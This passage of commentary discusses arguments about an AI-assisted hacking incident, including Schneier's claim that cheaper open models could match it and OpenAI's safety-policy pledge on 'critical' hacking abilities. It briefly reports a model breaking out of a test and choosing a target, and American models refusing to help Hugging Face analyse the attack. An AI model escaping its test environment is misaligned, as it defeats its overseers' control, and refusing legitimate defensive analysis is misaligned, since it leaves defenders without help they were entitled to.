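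Schneier generalises even further than Tenobrus. He argues that cheaper open models with better harnesses could have done the same, so pauses, export controls and kill switches are futile and defenders need the strongest models available. Tenobrus might not welcome that conclusion. Schneier's main evidence is that the Czech company Aisle used a smaller model to reproduce some of Mythos's results in finding software flaws. Finding flaws on request is a narrower feat than breaking out of a test and choosing a target, so this evidence doesn't establish his claim. His point about defence has better support, because American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack and it turned to a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2.

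OpenAI had also promised in its safety policy to halt further development of any model with "critical" hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that the attack seems to fit the policy's description of such abilities. OpenAI did not respond when Platformer asked whether the model qualified, but it told Fortune that it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report.
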